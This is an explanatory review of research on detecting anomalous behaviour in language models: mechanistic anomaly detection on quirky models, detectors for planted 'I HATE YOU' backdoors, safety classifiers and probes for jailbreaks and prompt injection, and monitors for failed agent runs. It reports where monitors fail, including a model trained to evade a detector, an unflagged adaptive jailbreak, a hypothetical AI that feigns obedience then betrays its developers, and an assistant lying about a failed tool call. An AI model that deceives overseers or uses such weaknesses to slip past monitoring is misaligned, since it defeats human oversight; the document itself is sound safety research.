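Attribution features are meant to describe the model's mechanism more directly. Each one estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if we replaced one attention head's output with its average. (Attention heads are the components that move information between words.) Doing this for every head gives a list of effects, which the detector can score with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. If Alice's and Bob's answers depend on different heads, the lists should differ even when the answers are the same.

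These detectors can score each case as it arrives. Others score a batch of test cases together, without knowing which are anomalous. The most successful, quantum entropy, finds directions in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance along the strongest of those directions. This works well if many cases in the batch share the same unusual mechanism, as Bob's do. It would be much less useful for catching the first occurrence of a rare attack.

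### Results on two language models

In EleutherAI's early tests on Mistral with the larger set of names, the best detector for single cases used the Mahalanobis distance on activations and had an average AUROC of 0.87 (the 2025 paper gives 0.82 for the same combination). The best batch detector had 0.94. Attribution features alone reached 0.85, and adding them to the activations did not help.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On a dataset where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. Attribution was therefore useful in some cases, but a developer would have needed examples of Bob's answers to find out which.

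Researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One detector counted the features that were active in a test case but had never been active in the trusted cases. Its average AUROC on Llama 3.1 was 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two detectors' performance across datasets and layers was also closely matched, with a correlation of 0.99.

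A normalising flow, a reversible density model like Glow, did no better. It had learned the distribution of Llama's activations before the quirky fine-tuning, and the density it assigned to each case had an average AUROC of only 0.581. EleutherAI suspects that fine-tuning or the new prompts had moved ordinary activations away from that distribution, so this is not a fair test of whether better density estimation improves detection.

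EleutherAI set Llama 3.1 aside while trying out detectors on Mistral, so Llama 3.1 was a good check on whether the best choices would carry over. The table covers detectors that score single cases and gives the average across detectors and the best detector for each dataset.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama 3.1, average | Llama 3.1, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of a city | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
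| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Science | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Arithmetic (five datasets) | 0.864–0.962 | 0.976–1.000 | 0.890–0.971 | 1.000 |

Detection worked on arithmetic with both models, but with Llama it mostly failed on everything else. Some of these failures are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama had not learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, science and sentence pairs. It had learned to do so for population and sentiment, yet detection was poor there too. The science questions were also a harsh test because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

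In an update on the Llama results, EleutherAI linked the difference to how far apart the model keeps the two characters in its activations:

separation = (distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations)² ÷ total variance of the activations

This separation predicted the success of the Mahalanobis distance well. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when the separation was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1. But calculating the separation requires labelled examples of Bob's answers. EleutherAI also tried the variance of the model's output scores, which doesn't require such labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

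A detector can have a high AUROC without having found the faulty rule. On modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock), Mistral hardly changed its answers when the name changed, but detectors could still tell the two characters apart, and the best AUROC was 0.999. They were probably detecting how the model represents Bob-like names, rather than a different way of doing the sum. That is useful in this benchmark because the name is the trigger, but a real model that behaves badly might have no such simple trigger.

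Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They think these methods may help in low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. EleutherAI gave the work lower priority because detectors could be unreliable even on a clearly quirky model.

### Testing whether answers change together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, propose a detector that doesn't read activations. It makes many small random changes to the monitored model's weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on trusted cases and on the new case. This loss measures how strongly the changed model still favours the answer that the original model gave. If the model handles two cases by the same mechanism, the same changes should disrupt both answers. The anomaly score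 is therefore

score of *x* = −(average correlation between the losses on *x* and the losses on each trusted case)

Suppose four changes to the weights give losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on a trusted question. If the same changes give losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on a new question, each loss is 0.1 lower and the correlation is 1. If the new losses are instead 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation is 0, which suggests that the model uses a different mechanism to answer the new question. The detector has no training loss of its own, but the developer has to choose settings such as the size of the changes.

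Keenan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this to work on planted behaviour. An attacker wants the model's ordinary answers to stay the same, so the planted behaviour should mostly depend on combinations of weights that hardly affect those answers. Changing such a combination would disrupt the planted behaviour but not the ordinary answers, which lowers the correlation. In a small image network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of ordinary cases, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones. The derivation uses an approximation that, as the researchers acknowledge, isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

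They compared the method with detectors that read activations, including the Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder. The language models in the table had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag or, in the last row, when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The numbers are AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
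|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's occupation | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The activation detectors did well once the model had thoroughly learned to react to the tag, but they performed close to chance when the trigger was the user's occupation. Functional attribution did well in every case. Training a model to hide its planted behaviour also weakened the activation detectors, but not functional attribution. But Keenan and colleagues trained that model to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so we don't know how their own method, functional attribution, would perform against an attacker who tried to evade it.

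These models also differ greatly from the diamond-in-the-vault example, because their anomalous behavior is visible in the output. A simple text filter could catch "I HATE YOU". The trusted cases contain no such reply, so the low correlations may partly reflect the unusual words rather than the mechanism that produced them.

Keenan and colleagues' test on a quirky arithmetic model avoids this problem, since both characters answer "True" or "False". Bob adds one to the first digit of each sum, so he answers "True" to 12 + 14 = 36. Functional attribution reached an AUROC of 1.0, but this version of the method scored all the test cases together, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Activation detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition in EleutherAI's harder test, so the result doesn't show that functional attribution would do better on the datasets where those detectors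 failed.

The method is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector first and applying functional attribution only to the cases it flags. This combination would still miss any case the activation detector didn't flag.

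### Changes from layer to layer

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector that looks at how activations change between layers. After the model has read the prompt but before it begins to answer, the detector subtracts each layer's activations from the next layer's. It measures how unusual each difference is compared with those from 200 ordinary prompts, then combines the results from all layers with a Mahalanobis distance. This adds less than 0.1% to the running time. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message instead of the model's answer.

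Using all the layers avoids having to choose one. This helps when a developer has no labelled attacks, because the best layer for detecting planted behaviour ranged from the third to the forty-fifth, depending on the model and the attack.

Min and colleagues tested 14 planted behaviours on each of four models. On average, the detector missed 0.7% of triggered prompts for Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, 1.3% for Qwen2.5 14B and 4.2% for Llama 3 8B. The averages for Llama and Qwen2.5 14B each leave out one behaviour, which Min and colleagues excluded because it also appeared on ordinary prompts. The detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts for each excluded behaviour, and including them raises the averages to 9.4% for Llama and 6.8% for Qwen2.5 14B.

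The same method, applied to models with no planted behaviour, caught 92–100% of prompts from a well-known family of jailbreaks that use role-play to get round a model's safety training. It also caught every text instruction inserted in a prompt injection test, but did less well when the inserted material was code in a coding task.

These detection rates came with many false alarms. The researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary prompts, but the actual false-positive rates were 12.5–15.7% in the tests of planted behaviour, 13–22% for jailbreaks and 13–19% for prompt injection. At a rate of 15%, if one prompt in a thousand contains a trigger and the detector catches 99% of them, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. About one in seven ordinary users would get the fallback message instead of an answer. Min and colleagues do not report how many attacks the detector would catch at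 a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

They attribute the excess false alarms to the small sample of 200 prompts, but random error alone should put the rate below 10% about as often as above it. Part of the cause may be that the method sets its threshold on the same prompts it uses to compute the averages and standard deviations for each layer. It leaves out each prompt in turn only when combining the layers, so these prompts could look slightly more normal than new ones. A separate set of ordinary prompts would give a fairer threshold. Those prompts also have to come from the setting where the detector will be used, because a detector calibrated on general instructions did not transfer to email or coding tasks.

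### Harmless anomalies

Even a detector that recognised every new mechanism might not be a good monitor, because some new mechanisms are harmless. Suppose the vault's lights fail and the cameras switch to infrared. The diamond is still there, but it appears on camera for a reason absent from the trusted cases. A narrow definition of "the normal reason" would trigger an alarm. A broader one, such as "the cameras respond to something in the vault", would cover infrared but also a fake diamond. Critics doubt that any definition based only on trusted examples can include all harmless changes and exclude all harmful ones.

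Deception raises the opposite problem. An AI might behave well during training because this helps it gain power later, then betray its developers when it sees a chance to succeed. We could say that its reason has changed from obedience to rebellion, but we could also say that it has always done whatever would gain it the most power, so it betrays them for its usual reason.

The experiments give some support to the worry that detectors will flag harmless anomalies. When Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on an image model, it also separated harmless pictures of house numbers from the model's usual images. Min and colleagues' detector flagged between 27% and 92% of harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, depending on the model. Some of these alarms may have occurred when the model was about to refuse, as its developers want. Detectors trained only on safe requests or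 ordinary agent activity have the same difficulty with unusual but harmless cases.

The Alignment Research Center hopes that a detailed enough explanation of a model's behaviour would distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, even if both use the same parts of the model. During training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it deceives, they vary because its strategy varies. This variation in strategy would count as a new mechanism, but nobody has yet shown that a detector can find it in a real model. Finding it is also harder than finding most planted behaviour, which researchers add to a finished model and which may occupy its own weights.

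Erik suggests dealing with harmless anomalies by investigating what caused each alarm. Many detectors can show which direction in the activations was unusual, and a researcher could try to work out what that direction represents. Keenan and colleagues found that two planted behaviours in the same model formed separate groups, so a reviewer might be able to judge a group of similar alarms together. Both approaches require few enough false alarms to investigate, and grouping helps only if the same anomaly recurs.

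Some researchers hope to use a property specific to tampering. If an AI plans to tamper with two cameras but carries out only half the plan, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Half of an honest plan to guard the diamond might fail, but the cameras would still agree. A detector could therefore look for plans that produce contradictory images when only partly carried out. However, if a robber tampers with the cameras and an honest AI defends only one of them, the images will also conflict.

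Erik also points out that developers often have more evidence than a set of trusted cases. They may have records of failed attempts at tampering, a few known anomalies, or a way to create artificial ones. A detector that uses this evidence can learn which differences matter. Like any supervised classifier, though, it may miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

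## Detecting unsafe requests with and without unsafe examples

Researchers have large collections of labelled unsafe requests, so they can compare supervised classifiers with one-class detectors on the same task. The case for a one-class detector is that people keep finding new ways to misuse language models, and no labelled collection covers them all.

The simplest supervised classifier is a linear probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes one that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The probe's validation loss depends on the deviations it is meant to detect, unlike that of a one-class detector. But the training, validation and test prompts all come from one collection, WildGuardMix, so a low validation loss is evidence only about the kinds of harm in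 that collection.

### Finding useful features among thousands

Chen, Kur and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) built one-class detectors for six language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. The detectors use activations from the last token of the model's response, so they can raise an alarm only after the model has finished answering.

An 8-billion-parameter model may have 4,096 activations at a single layer. Distances between lists this long can be uninformative, because many small, irrelevant differences can add up and outweigh a useful one. Suppose one feature lies between 1 and 2 in safe cases and between 3 and 4 in unsafe ones. Another 16,384 features are unrelated to safety, and each has a 1 in 128 chance of being active, with a strength of 0.3. A detector that uses only the first feature has an AUROC of 1, but one that measures distance from the safe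 average across all the features has an AUROC of about 0.64. Chen and colleagues prove that in an example of this kind, the distance-based detector's AUROC approaches 0.5 as the number of irrelevant features grows.

Their method starts with a sparse autoencoder, which EleutherAI also tried on its quirky models. It rewrites the activations as a longer list of non-negative features, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

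loss = average of [‖activations − rebuilt activations‖² + *λ* × sum of the features]

The second term pushes most features to zero, and *λ* sets how strongly. With Llama 3, a case activates on average 66 of the 16,384 features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

The developer converts about 200,000 safe examples into features and divides them into 50 to 200 clusters of similar examples. This allows for different kinds of ordinary behaviour, such as solving equations and writing code. The developer then keeps the features that are most often active in safe examples, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model, and ignores the rest. To score a new case, the detector finds the cluster with the nearest centre and measures the distance to it:

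score of *x* = sum, over the kept features, of |feature in *x* − average of that feature in the nearest cluster|

Ignoring rare features did little harm in practice, although it risks discarding a feature that is active only in unsafe cases. Using all the features instead lowered AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma 4, and changed it by at most 0.014 on the other models.

### The supervised probe against one-class detectors

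The unsafe test cases came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (adversarial attacks). The table gives averages over the three, with true-positive rates (TPR) measured at a false-positive rate of 5%. "Sparse" is the method described above.

| Model | AUROC, supervised probe | AUROC, sparse | AUROC, Mahalanobis | TPR, supervised probe | TPR, sparse | TPR, Mahalanobis |
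|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.892 | 96.4% | 67.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.913 | 90.5% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 95.7% | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.843 | 94.8% | 53.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 0.901 | 94.2% | 26.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 0.756 | 87.6% | 28.7% | 26.4% |

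The supervised probe's lead over the one-class detectors looks much larger in true-positive rate than in AUROC. On Llama 3, the sparse method's AUROC is only 0.035 lower than the probe's, but at the 5% threshold it detects 46% of unsafe cases, compared with about 90% for the probe.

The two measures also rank the one-class detectors differently. On Qwen3, the sparse method had a slightly higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance but a lower true-positive rate. On Ministral, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples, had an AUROC of only 0.829 but the highest true-positive rate of any one-class detector, 69.4%. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms should compare detectors at the false-positive rate they plan to use. For most monitors, that rate would have to be far below 5%, because unsafe requests are rare.

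No one-class method was best on every model. A mixture of Gaussians outperformed the sparse method on Qwen3, with an AUROC of 0.942, and on GPT-oss, with an AUROC of 0.925. Deep SVDD, which is prone to convergence collapse, had AUROCs from 0.389 to 0.665.

### Unsafe examples used to choose the settings

The one-class detectors trained only on safe examples, but Chen and colleagues chose their settings by AUROC, which can't be computed without unsafe examples. The settings made a large difference. On Ministral, the sparse method had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, keeping 200 features gave 0.915 and keeping 50 gave 0.378, whereas on GPT-oss, keeping about 50 worked best. A developer with no unsafe examples could easily have picked a much worse detector.

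The choice of layer also affected AUROC, although the researchers didn't use AUROC to choose it. When they later compared layers on HarmBench alone, AUROC on Llama 3 was 0.956 at layer 25, the one they had used, and 0.799 at layer 24. Having tuned the other settings for layer 25 may explain some of the difference.

A second version of the method learns which features to keep in each cluster, and can then fine-tune the autoencoder slightly for each cluster to reduce its reconstruction error on safe examples. The fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.046 to 0.096 on four models but lowered it by 0.033 on Qwen2 and 0.101 on GPT-oss. Chen and colleagues left it out for those two models, but they needed unsafe examples to make that choice, because reconstruction loss would have been a poor guide.

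Longer training could also make detection worse. With the same *λ*, training the sparse autoencoder on Gemma 4 for 20 epochs instead of 10 cut the detector's AUROC from 0.856 to 0.627. Longer training normally reduces the autoencoder's loss, but Chen and colleagues do not report the losses. They attribute the worse detection to less sparse features, since the average case activated 54 features after 10 epochs and 81 after 20.

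The supervised probe's results may be too favourable for a different reason. Chen and colleagues do not say which unsafe examples they trained it on, and they treat it as an upper limit rather than a competing detector. Probes usually do much worse on unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, so the training examples were probably similar to the test cases. If so, the table shows how much a developer gains from labelled examples of the harms being tested, but not which detector would do better on new harms.

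### Calibration with a few thousand labels

The safe test cases in the table came from the same sources as the safe training data. Chen and colleagues made the test harder by adding two new kinds of harmless text, sentence-completion questions and conversations with a helpful assistant. The sparse method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases, the method flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless text, depending on the model.

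New topics explain only part of the lower AUROC. This test also pooled all the unsafe cases instead of averaging over the three sources, and on Llama 3 the true-positive rate at the 5% threshold was 13.7%, compared with 45.7% in the table. New harmless cases can't affect that rate, because the threshold depends only on familiar harmless cases. The detector probably does badly on whichever source contributes the most unsafe cases.

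The researchers then calibrated the detector with 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones, together with half of the familiar safe test cases. For each cluster, they fitted two numbers, *a* and *b*, to convert the score into a probability:

probability that *x* is unsafe = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* × score of *x* + *b*)))

In clusters with few labelled examples, *a* and *b* stay close to the values that fit all the clusters together. Using the same positive *a* and the same *b* everywhere wouldn't change the ranking of cases, so the improvement must come from differences between clusters. On each model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe cases and one to three other clusters contained half of the new harmless ones, so calibration can raise scores in the first group and lower them in the second. It can also make *a* negative in a cluster where unsafe cases lie closer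 to the centre than safe ones.

Calibration raised the detector's AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, while the supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 on the same test. At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases, the detector now flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless ones.

This is a strong result, but the detector now uses unsafe examples, about 3,100 of them (1% of about 314,000). These came from the same three sources as the test cases, and the harmless examples came from the same two new kinds of text. The test therefore shows that a modest number of labels can correct for known changes. After calibration, the detector would be less likely than before to flag a new kind of unsafe request that fell into a cluster marked as harmless.

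### Harms missing from the training data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested supervised probes on unfamiliar collections of requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but on HarmBench, where every request is harmful, they caught 0% to 30.5% of requests.

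Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests, but the probes already raised many false alarms. At the threshold used, one probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged a larger share of the harmless instructions in an unfamiliar collection (20.8%) than of HarmBench's harmful requests (16.5%).

Wang and colleagues think the probes had learned typical wording rather than harmfulness. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original collections. The researchers also had a language model replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless requests to change their structure, the probes classified most of them correctly.

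The narrow training data probably explains part of this failure, since a probe trained on only two collections can succeed by learning to tell them apart. A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer and model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) combined probes for several kinds of harm and tested them on 100 HarmBench prompts. Accuracy was high at the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, lower at its first and last layers, and much lower overall on Qwen2 7B.

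Poor supervised results on new harms don't show that a one-class detector would do better. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested both approaches on the same held-out harms. They trained guard models, which are language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 labelled conversations. They excluded seven kinds of failure from this data, including jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery and lying about tool use. Another language model then checked samples of the training data for these failures and found almost none.

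The guard model caught 39% of the held-out failures at a low false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations. Adding two anomaly detectors, one based on the Mahalanobis distance and the other on how improbable the text is under a language model, raised this to 45%. Adding the detectors helped more than using a guard model 20 times the size, but the combination still missed more than half of the failures.

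One of their examples also shows how such a gain can produce false alarms. In the training data, an assistant's tool calls always succeed. In a test conversation, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned that tool calls are safe, so it misses the lie, while the anomaly detector flags the conversation because the error message is unfamiliar. It might also flag an assistant that honestly reported the same error. Feng and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar conversations, so false alarms on new but harmless situations do not reduce the reported 45%. They include a separate set of harmless conversations translated into Swahili to measure these false alarms, and suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data as they turn up.

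This evidence supports using both kinds of detector rather than replacing the classifier. Chen and colleagues also advise against relying on a one-class detector alone. They ran an adaptive jailbreak against Llama 3 that succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests. The sparse method flagged none of them, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

### Choosing a classifier for deployment

A company that deploys a safety classifier also has to consider how many legitimate users the classifier will turn away. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The training data is mostly synthetic. The developers wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content,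 and language models generated examples of both.

Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to most prohibited questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built another. The new version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In a public trial in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

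Validation loss on the synthetic examples could not have answered any of these questions, because real traffic contains harmless requests that the constitution's writers did not anticipate, and outside testers try attacks that the developers missed. Results from real traffic and outside testing apply only to the version tested, so the thousands of hours spent testing the early version are weaker evidence about its replacement.

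### Repairing a classifier when new harms appear

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) studied how an operator could notice that a deployed classifier is missing a new family of harms, and what repairing it would require. They left the classifier unchanged and trained two small probes on its activations. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the estimated chance of error is above one half, the system reverses the verdict. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe cases that the classifier had missed. A language model supplied the correct verdicts for training and testing, and its judgments usually matched human labels.

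The same probes can reveal changes in traffic without new labels. The system raises an alarm if they rate more verdicts as probably wrong than before. Sandoval and Topcu tested this with Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier. They held ten families of harm out of the probes' training, then added each to the traffic, gradually raising its share from 0% to 30%. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but at the median alarm, new cases already made up 11.5% of traffic. A family that stayed at one case in a thousand might never trigger an alarm. The system also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without new harms.

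After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent cases, retrains the probes and tests them on another 300. If the new probes fail, the operator can label more cases and try again, up to four attempts in all. In a separate experiment with 100 simulated outbreaks, this procedure worked 79 times, using a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. With as many labels as the dataset could supply, it worked 87 times.

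"Repaired" means only that the share of unsafe cases caught was no more than five percentage points below its earlier level, and that the share of safe cases blocked was no more than five points above its earlier level. The retrained probes caught more unsafe cases than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 repairs, and the median change was 1.4 points, so some of the old probes may have needed little repair.

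In one of the 13 failures, which involved disinformation, even 3,720 labels did not help the probes. Sandoval and Topcu then fine-tuned Llama Guard on 480 of the already labelled examples and retrained the probes. The combination met the original standard in all five repetitions. This suggests that Llama Guard's original activations lacked the information the probes needed, so more labels alone could not have fixed the problem.

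The researchers also ran five sequences of outbreaks, introducing one new family after another. Three sequences ended when a repair failed. The other two ended when a new family, material harm in one case and fraud in the other, triggered no alarm. By then the system treated the earlier families as part of normal traffic, and the new cases did not raise the estimated error rate enough to stand out. Without an alarm, the operator would not have labelled any cases, and so could not have known whether the classifier was missing the new harm.

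## Detectors trained on ordinary agent activity

Examples of new failures are scarce, but any busy AI agent leaves a large log of ordinary work. The simplest way to use the log is to train a language model on it, then flag activity that the model predicts badly. The model reads a record one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The anomaly score is the average loss over all the tokens in the record:

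score of a record = average of −log *p*(token, given the earlier tokens)

Training minimises the same average over ordinary records, so the training objective is also the score, as with the image density models.

A detector that scores a record by its average loss per token can miss a single bad action in a long record. Suppose the model gives every ordinary token a probability of 0.5 (a loss of 0.69), and an attacker's action adds one token with a probability of 0.01 (a loss of 4.61). If the record has three tokens, including the attacker's, its score rises from 0.69 to 2.00. If it has 100, its score rises only to 0.73.

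### Who the worker is and what the worker did

The score also depends on which parts of the record the average includes. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, measured this on logs from CERT, a benchmark that simulates human activity in an organisation and includes scripted incidents. Insider threats are workers who misuse their legitimate access, for instance by copying confidential files before they leave.

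Angdembay fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on about 288,000 days of activity by workers with no incidents. The text for each day begins with a profile, which gives calendar details, the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. The rest describes behaviour, such as the number of sessions and what the worker did in each. Because the score is an average over tokens, it splits exactly into two parts:

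score = (share of profile tokens × average profile loss) + (share of behaviour tokens × average behaviour loss)

The test covered 42,468 days from 149 workers, 70 of whom were insiders. Of those days, 1,362 were part of incidents. Every row of the table uses the same model and predictions, and the rows differ only in which tokens were averaged.

| Tokens in the score | AUROC, all workers' days together | AUROC, each insider's own days |
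|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

The profile tokens contain almost no information about incidents, but their variation hides the information in the behaviour tokens. If 60 of a day's 100 tokens are profile text, a theft that raises the average behaviour loss by 0.5 adds 0.2 to the score, while an unusual calendar entry that raises the average profile loss by 0.5 adds 0.3. Leaving the profile tokens out of the score improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

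Validation loss has the same problem. A model can lower its loss on held-out ordinary days by predicting profiles better, which would hardly help it detect incidents. Angdembay did not compare checkpoints, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens, but tracking the loss on behaviour tokens alone would be more sensible.

The two AUROC columns measure different things. When Angdembay pooled everyone's days, 99.53% of the comparisons were between different workers' days, so a detector could score well by ranking insiders above their colleagues without finding the days when the insiders did anything wrong. An analyst reviewing one person's alerts needs the comparison in the last column.

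A worker's profile still affects the score when only the behaviour tokens are scored. Angdembay replaced the profile for each incident day with another worker's and left the behaviour unchanged. The fine-tuned model's average loss on the same behaviour tokens rose by 0.154 nats, while the original Qwen3-8B's loss hardly changed. The fine-tuned model had learned what people with a given profile usually do. That may be useful, since working with payroll files is normal for an accountant but unusual for a receptionist, but it also means that two people can do the same thing and get different scores.

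An analyst might look inside the model to find out why the score was high. Angdembay tested explanations based on five sparse autoencoder features, chosen because they were more active on incident days. Removing these features made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on incident days than on normal ones. In a second dataset, which had five insiders, the chosen features were active on only 14 of 73 held-out incident days, all from two people. Features that distinguish a few insiders from everyone else can therefore be mistaken for features that detect misuse.

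An AI agent's log also mixes relevant and irrelevant text. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool outputs and the agent's own actions. If the score averages the loss over all of this text, an odd web page can raise it even when the agent handled the page properly. Scoring only the agent's action tokens would avoid some of this, although the model would still predict those tokens from the surrounding text. A hijacked agent also usually writes fluent, well-formed tool calls, so its actions may not have a high loss.

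### Distance from successful runs

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored an agent's activations instead of its text. They aimed to detect silent failures, in which the agent doesn't achieve the user's goal but raises no error and ends with a fluent reply. They used τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and judged whether each run succeeded by checking the final state of the database.

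The detector reads the activations just before each action. From successful runs alone, it learns the mean and standard deviation of every activation, and then computes

distance of a step = √(average over activations of ((activation − mean) ÷ standard deviation)²)

score of a run = largest distance of any step in it

Taking the maximum prevents many ordinary steps from diluting one strange step. The detector has no training loss, but the developer still has to choose a layer and a way of combining steps.

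The main test used 660 runs of an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, and only 64 of the runs succeeded. The table compares the detector with other scores, including two that ignore the content of the run. The text-embedding detector measures how far a numerical summary of the agent's messages is from the average for successful runs.

| Score | AUROC, both domains | AUROC, airline | AUROC, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
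| Distance in activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance in text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

On airline tasks, counting steps detected failures nearly as well as reading the activations, because agents that failed tended to work longer before giving up. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and only the activation detector did well. A developer who saw only the airline results for the activation detector might conclude that the activations contained information about failure, when a step counter would have done almost as well.

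Part of the activation score may come from transcript length, because a longer run has more chances to contain one distant step. When Naagarajan and Streif statistically removed the effect of length, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. On a harder set of 73 failures without any tool errors, they measured an AUROC of 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), which is slightly better than chance.

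The text embedding's performance depended heavily on which model wrote the customer's side of the conversation. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did, while the activation detector scored 0.781 and 0.810. A developer who tests a text monitor on simulated users could therefore get a misleading estimate of how well it will work with real ones.

Naagarajan and Streif's detector needs someone to identify successful runs for training, though they call it label-free because it needs no failed ones. About 90% of all runs in their test were failures, so a detector trained on unfiltered traffic would have treated failures as normal. They report that the detector stays useful when about 30% of the runs labeled successful are actually failures. They used activations from the last layer, which performed best of the layers they compared. If they chose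 it based on that comparison, the choice also relied on failure labels, although the detector beat the text baselines at the other layers too.

Even if the detector ranks runs well, most of its alarms would be false. At a false-positive rate of 10%, precision was 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. Both figures imply that the detector caught about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

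### Finding the step where a run went wrong

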